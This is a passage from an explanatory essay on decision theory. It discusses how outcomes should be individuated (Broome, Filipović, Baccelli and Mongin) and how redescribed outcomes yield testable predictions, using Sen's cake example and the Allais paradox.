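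This limit gives the theory content again, but Broome's rule requires a judgment about which values are reasonable, and the formula can't supply it. Decision theory was supposed to take people's values as given and check only that they fit together, a view that philosophers trace to David Hume. People who think that wisdom can't be codified will say that the judgment about values is what matters. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that Broome's argument does not defeat the Humean view.

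Filipović objects that Broome's rule is hard to apply. Suppose the traveller doesn't want to stay at home because he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To decide whether this justifies splitting "home", we have to know whether feeling silly makes the day worse. That seems to depend on whether he is right to mind it, which is what we were trying to find out. If feeling silly justifies a split, it is unclear why the investor's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen does not. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that rules such as the ban on circular preferences hold in only some kinds of decision.

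An alternative is to count outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the available limits. Under it, a theorist can't excuse the investor by citing a distinction that the investor doesn't draw himself. But it is hard to check, because few people who choose A and D could say whether "nothing" meant the same to them in both choices. And if the investor sincerely reports that he prefers one kind of Fiat share to the other, his choices are excused under this limit but not under Broome's.

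### What the claim can still rule out

An observer can test the claim without deciding which values are reasonable. To do this, the observer must fix the outcomes before looking at the choices and give each outcome the same utility wherever it occurs. Suppose we agree that the doctor cares only about recovery and death, and we know her probabilities. If she prescribes penicillin when the chance of allergy is 40% and the other drug when it is 5%, no utilities that put recovery above death will fit her choices. Her attitude to risk won't justify these choices either. We could still add an outcome, such as a side effect she wants to avoid, but we would then expect this concern to influence what she prescribes to other patients.

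A good redescription of the outcomes leads to new predictions that we can check. The economist Amartya Sen imagined someone who takes the middle-sized piece of cake from a plate of three, but takes the smallest when the largest has been removed. This looks inconsistent, since the middle-sized piece was available both times. If the person is politely leaving the largest available piece for somebody else, however, taking the middle-sized piece is a different outcome in each case. They should then take the second-largest piece from a plate of four, and the largest when nobody else wants any.

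We could test the regret explanation of Allais's choices in a similar way, by asking people which option they would want a friend to pick for them if they would never learn that there had been a choice. They couldn't then regret turning down a certain million. If they would still want the friend to pick A over B and D over C, regret is not the explanation, and a risk function like Buchak's fits better. If they would want B instead of A, regret was the outcome they had been avoiding, and expected utility can describe their choices.
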